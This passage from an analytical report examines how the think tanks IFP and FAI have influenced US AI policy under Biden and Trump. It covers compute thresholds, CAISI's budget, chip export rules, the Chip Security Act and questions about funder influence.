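The government would also spend several billion dollars training models larger than any company could justify commercially, to discover dangerous abilities years early. The project might create the danger it was supposed to study, but Hammond accepted that risk because he preferred to meet a dangerous model under controlled conditions. His argument depends on the isolation working, and he offered little evidence that it would.

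Two months later, Hammond's *Developing a National AI Strategy* (2023), a comment to the White House science office, made the narrower recommendation that companies register in advance any training run that would use more than about 10^26 calculations. When President Biden's executive order on AI adopted the same figure as a threshold for reporting and safety tests, Hammond praised it to Congress. He told the subcommittee that the threshold was about 100 times the compute used for GPT-4, but his earlier comment implied a factor of ten, and outsiders could only estimate such figures. He conceded that compute is an imperfect measure of danger but defended it as a simple way to single out a few companies and leave everyone else alone.

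This position puts him at odds with many deregulators. He supported Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a national security law, to make AI companies disclose information. In the theses he also wrote that Washington's lobby for faster AI development far outweighed its lobby for safety. But he considers most proposed AI regulation premature, because it would lock in rules for a technology that is still changing. He opposes broad licensing, Europe's AI Act and a patchwork of state safety laws. He also argued that the Biden administration's extra checks on agencies' own use of AI made a systemic failure of government more likely.

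The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied to the theses point by point in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain't One*. He called the case for overseeing the leading AI companies overwhelming, but thought government would certainly fail if agencies adopted AI with no such checks. He also doubted Hammond's hope that Congress would become as productive as it was under Franklin Roosevelt. He would rather Congress settle a few large questions and let the rest of the government react on its own. His approach is more realistic about Congress, but it gives the executive branch more of the unchecked power that Hammond fears.

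Hammond's own program has a similar problem, because an agency that can read every email and detect every violation is better equipped for mass surveillance. He offered a partial answer in his testimony, suggesting that Congress use AI to monitor agencies almost in real time, an idea he called "Inspector General-GPT". This would help only if Congress wanted to restrain the agencies.

On China, Hammond's 2023 comment mostly anticipated IFP's work on chips. He wanted more money and better software for BIS, and controls built into the chips. But he opposed cutting off Chinese companies' remote access to American cloud services, because renting would keep them under US jurisdiction and might reduce demand for Chinese alternatives. Rhodium's strict scenario, in contrast, ends that access. In May 2026, Hammond published an *American Affairs* article on China's industrial policy for AI.

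That month he also published the essay "Time to Take AI Consciousness Seriously". The title suggests a change of emphasis from the theses. There he had doubted that minds much larger than ours would necessarily be conscious, and he thought creating artificial minds was more likely to lower the moral status of humans than to make machines into moral persons.

### "Super intelligence" and the courts

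When Hammond renamed FAI's AI program Super Intelligence Policy on November 2, 2026, he argued that the term "artificial intelligence" covers everything from spam filters to systems that make major mathematical discoveries, and that lawmakers need a separate name for the latter. He defined super intelligence as highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects and may soon surpass people in every kind of thinking. He added that today's best models already qualify "by any commonsense definition".

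The AI models fit Hammond's own definition, at least when companies run them as agents. He noted that they work in teams for weeks, find software flaws that people missed for decades and contribute to scientific research. The definition requires superiority in several respects, without specifying a number. It also mentions surpassing people at everything, but as a forecast, not a requirement.

His claim about "any" commonsense definition goes too far. Many people use "AGI" to mean something better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and Kapoor and his colleagues reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. Hammond once used the term for something more extreme, a unified superintelligence that he described in the theses as avoidable, inherently destabilizing and a direct threat to the state. If he still meant that, his announcement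 would have been an emergency warning. His new use of the term helps separate powerful agents from simple software, but his older arguments about superintelligence don't apply to everything it now covers.

FAI is also preparing for court disputes over AI. In June 2026 it started Frontier Legal Defense, with Tim Hwang as its public voice. In FAI's *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program*, Hwang said that AI developers had neglected the law for too long and were now facing the consequences. The program is recruiting litigators to work on copyright, liability for harm, administrative law and national security. According to FAI's *Frontier Legal Defense* page, the program targets concentrated power, established companies that seek special advantages and government overreach.

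Suing the government is compatible with wanting it to be more capable, since Hammond's narrow corridor requires a society strong enough to resist the state. But the program can also serve FAI's donors. On October 30, FAI published a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI, which FAI lists as a corporate supporter.

### What it would cost to equip one agency

Hammond rarely estimates what state capacity would cost. IFP's Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis did so for CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, in their May 2026 estimate. CAISI's $15 million a year comes from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. To calculate what CAISI needs, they listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given it and estimated the staff required for each.

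| Cost | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Support staff, overhead, contractors and compute | about 32 |
| **Total** | **84** |

They assumed a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. That makes about $350,000 a person, so the amounts in the first four rows would pay for roughly 150 people. They then added leadership and support staff, 10% for other overhead, 10% for contractors and 8% for compute. Compute comes to only about $6 million by this formula, so even a fully equipped CAISI could test other people's models but couldn't do what Hammond proposed in 2023 and train giant models of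 its own.

The result depends heavily on the staffing estimates, which came from talks with AI testing organizations and comparisons with similar bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Using one salary for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. The Action Plan only recommends these jobs, so the government could legally drop some of them.

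Weinbaum and Tellis also estimated that a limited version of CAISI would cost $26 million. This version would run basic tests for the most serious risks but do little work with industry or other countries. The administration requested $27 million for 2027, about what that version would cost. The gap between $27 million and $84 million therefore mostly reflects a disagreement about how much CAISI should do.

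Support for a larger CAISI budget extends beyond IFP. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued that the center had the right focus but too little capacity. A draft bill from June 2026 would authorize $100 million a year through 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI also needs the White House's permission to use its capacity. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the White House had reined in the center that month as national security concerns grew.

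## How far have they shaped policy under Biden and Trump?

Governments have done several things that IFP or FAI recommended, but a match alone doesn't show influence, because the proposal and the policy may just draw on the same ideas. It also matters which came first, whether an official document or a participant credits the think tank, and what else could explain the decision. A citation shows that somebody used the work. An official's account of adopting a proposal would be much better evidence, but officials seldom give one.

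### Biden's orders on AI

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure. It required the Defense and Energy departments to each choose at least three federal sites that companies could lease for gigawatt-scale data centers. The companies had to supply enough clean power for the data centers and protect their models against theft. IFP had been writing about the same problems in *Compute in America* since June 2024, and the order offered companies much the same terms as IFP's proposed special compute zones.

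IFP published its full plan for the zones in February 2025, after Biden had signed the order, so only its earlier reports could have influenced it. Officials also had other sources. In September 2024 the White House met the heads of AI companies and utilities and set up a task force on data centers, and OpenAI was then lobbying for five-gigawatt sites. The order doesn't name a think tank, but executive orders seldom do. IFP may well have helped, though the public record doesn't show whether it did.

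President Trump left the order in place for six months, then revoked it on July 23, 2025 and signed his own. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* presents the new order as a way to build American capacity on American soil. The new order kept the offer of federal land and cut environmental review further. It dropped the clean-power rule, which IFP had criticized, but also the demand that companies protect their models. These security conditions were a more distinctive IFP contribution than the provisions on land and permits, which industry was already asking for.

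Biden's October 2023 order on AI used the compute threshold that FAI's Samuel Hammond had recommended in July. Other researchers had proposed the same figure that summer, so the match is weak evidence that officials took it from Hammond. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

### The AI Action Plan

Early in 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. The Institute for Progress (2025) sent twelve recommendations on March 15, four months before the plan came out.

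| IFP's recommendation, March 2025 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Special compute zones | Federal land and faster permits, without IFP's security bargain |
| Prizes for open-source models | Support for open models, but no prizes |
| Free hosting of open models on a national research cloud | Wider access to that cloud, but no free hosting |
| A large program to understand how models work internally | A program led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
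| Research on tamper-resistant chips and servers | No such program |
| Research on software with mathematical proofs of correctness | No such program |
| A pilot data center secure against state-backed hackers | Standards for secure military and intelligence data centers, but no pilot |
| A national security mission for the AI Safety Institute | National security testing by CAISI, the institute's new name |
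| Easier immigration for AI researchers and founders | Nothing |
| Higher export limits for chips with location checks | A proposal to explore location checks, without the higher limits |
| Controls on the H20 | Nothing |
| More money and legal powers for BIS | More monitoring abroad, but no new money |

Two recommendations, on understanding models and on the AI Safety Institute, have close counterparts in the plan. Four have no counterpart, and the rest match in part. Those four include recommendations on skilled immigration, one of IFP's main subjects, and on Nvidia's H20 chip, where the administration was moving in the opposite direction that month.

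Even the close matches may have come from elsewhere. The Commerce Department had already renamed the AI Safety Institute and turned it toward national security in June. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a widely read appeal for research on how models work in April. The plan doesn't credit IFP, but that isn't evidence against its influence, because the administration asked everyone who commented to let the government reuse their comments "without attribution", and IFP agreed.

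In *Biography*, Dean Ball describes himself as the plan's primary staff drafter and a senior fellow at FAI. He was at the Mercatus Center before the White House and joined FAI afterwards, according to a Federalist Society profile, *Dean W. Ball* (2025). His fellowship therefore shows that FAI could recruit the plan's drafter, not that it had shaped his draft. An earlier connection is possible, because Ball also lists FAI, without dates, among the publishers of his policy work. He would know more than the documents show, but he doesn't say in *Biography* which outside proposals he used.

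### Decisions on chip sales

The restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip was closer to what the Institute for Progress had proposed. In its March 2025 comments, the institute recommended controls on data center chips with more than two terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That limit was above the best Chinese chip's 1.6 terabytes per second and well below the H20's 4.0. On April 9 the government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

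IFP's longer paper on the H20 came out that same month, so the March comments are more likely to have had an influence. But the leaders of the House committee on China had already asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January. Nvidia's disclosure included the government's reason, the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, but not who had persuaded the government.

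The restriction lasted about three months. In July 2025, after lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August it agreed to take 15% of the revenue. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. BIS issued a rule implementing the policy in January 2026.

That was a clear defeat for IFP, which had just estimated how much of the US lead such sales could erase. In its January newsletter, published the same month that BIS carried out the policy, IFP reported that the *Financial Times* had cited its H200 analysis and that the White House Council of Economic Advisers had cited its research in a report on AI and economic divergence. The H200 licenses were still in force in December 2026, when Rhodium Group treated their withdrawal as one possible future.

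The administration came closer to IFP's position on Blackwell chips. IFP published its case against selling the B30A in October 2025, as Trump prepared to meet President Xi. Trump did not approve the sale, and the January rule left Blackwell chips out. But several of his senior advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had reportedly opposed the sale too. IFP's figures may have helped them make their case, though none has publicly said so.

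Chinese companies could still use Blackwells outside China. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of Aivres, a California subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The customers included ByteDance and Alibaba.

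### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS moved to close that route in mid-November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

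The rule took effect on November 19. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies. It formally withdrew most of Biden's January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had stopped enforcing months after Biden left office.

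Some of this resembles advice from IFP, which in March 2025 named Malaysia and Singapore as suspected smuggling routes. It noted that companies in most countries could buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a license, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could collect about 100,000. But IFP wanted to reward chips with location checks, while the exception in the new rule depends on where the buyer is headquartered. At FAI, Hammond had argued in 2023 against cutting off Chinese customers' remote access at all.

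The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules. Rhodium Group calls the episode Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "Commerce coup".

A scandal explains the rule's timing better than any policy paper does. Earlier that month, leaks had exposed Huang's ties to an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying US compute to Chinese customers. According to Rhodium Group, reports followed that Commerce had paused its inquiry into the company after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. The rule appeared days after Huang stepped down (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

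The idea was older than the scandal. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the measure could help the department answer its critics. Bessent's staff may have read IFP's work, but the known causes are enough to explain the rule.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering a more permanent measure against smuggling, the Chip Security Act. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, two months after IFP proposed higher export limits for chips with location checks. The bill is stricter than IFP's proposal in that it would require security measures for the chips it covers. It would also give the Commerce Department more choice about what those measures are.

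*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and could choose periodic on-site audits instead of the timed signals IFP favors. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that smugglers could move chips before an audit they expected. The objection is fair because the text doesn't require surprise inspections.

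The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

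The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on a move to add three export control measures to the defense bill. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted included, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Chip Security Act had not yet become law. IFP supports its central idea, but it is unclear whether IFP or FAI has endorsed the Act itself.

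### The letter on DNA orders

IFP and FAI can at least claim credit for organizing the June 2026 open letter to Congress on screening DNA orders. Alongside it, IFP published a report by the biosecurity group Sentinel Bio on securing the DNA supply chain. Getting the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to sign the letter was an achievement, although FAI lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company as supporters.

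The AI Action Plan had already called for institutions with federal research money to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. The letter asked Congress for a rule that would also cover private buyers. It is unclear what Congress did next, so the letter is evidence that the two organizations can assemble powerful allies, but not yet that they can get a law passed.

### When FAI's people lost, or followed

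Around the start of June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced AI models. Ball, then at FAI, called the order a mistake that prepared the way for a licensing system and described the decision to classify the details as "egregious", in remarks quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Ball had drafted the administration's main AI plan less than a year earlier but couldn't stop the order. He considered it a victory for officials worried about safety and a surprising defeat for the group around David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar until March. Transformer credited White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who revived the order after Trump pulled it at the last minute. FAI lets its fellows disagree, and Ball was speaking for himself,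 so the order was a defeat for him but not necessarily for FAI.

The dates make it more likely that FAI adopted the term "super intelligence" from the government than that it supplied it. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order applied to official documents and communications and followed a summit with technology executives. Five days after signing it, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Hammond renamed FAI's program on November 2, almost a month after that announcement, though he gave his own reasons for the name.

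The force could still give both organizations a chance to influence policy. Clayton has promised a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026). The force plans to consult public interest groups as well as companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its vice chairs, federal personnel chief Scott Kupor, had discussed the rules for firing civil servants on IFP's podcast that June, according to the Institute for Progress. IFP therefore has some access to Kupor, but it is unclear whether he will take its advice on AI.

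### Do funders steer policy through think tanks?

Some critics worry mainly about who funds the proposals. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through another group, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, warned about conflicts of interest when outsiders pay congressional staff. Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

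This criticism applies less to FAI's part-time fellowship for conservatives, because FAI doesn't pay the fellows to work in a congressional office. But a fellowship's organizers can still influence policy by choosing whom the fellows meet and which arguments they hear. FAI received close to $1 million from Open Philanthropy for its own work on AI safety, so the question of what funders get for their money applies to it too.

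Sacks makes a more partisan version of the charge. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win regulations that would favor it, which Anthropic denied. According to Rhodium Group, after Huang's resignation Sacks portrayed the affair as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. Sacks is hardly neutral, since he has invested in technology companies and lost the fight over the June order. Neither he nor Stretton was writing specifically about IFP or FAI.

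IFP generally answers such concerns by saying that it refuses corporate money and that most of its grants aren't tied to projects. These rules make it hard for a donor to buy a particular conclusion, but a foundation can still support people who already agree with it, which is an easier way to get the same result. FAI says its fellows are free to express their own views. Ball's attack on the testing order supports this, because many funders of AI safety work favor such tests. But FAI also has donors who oppose regulation, so its fellows can take either side without upsetting all its donors.

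Caleb Watney's roles as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and a board member of IFP could conflict. His board seat gives him a legal duty to act in IFP's interest, but a grantmaker should be willing to fund a better applicant instead. Funders sometimes sit on the boards of groups they support, but Watney also co-founded IFP.

For now, someone other than Watney could decide on IFP's AI grants, because Luke Muehlhauser's team may still make some grants for US AI policy. Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually take over all of them. He also oversees the Abundance and Growth Fund, which works in several of IFP's other fields. Watney could leave the board, or Coefficient Giving could publish a rule that keeps him out of decisions about IFP. It is unclear whether he already stays out of them.
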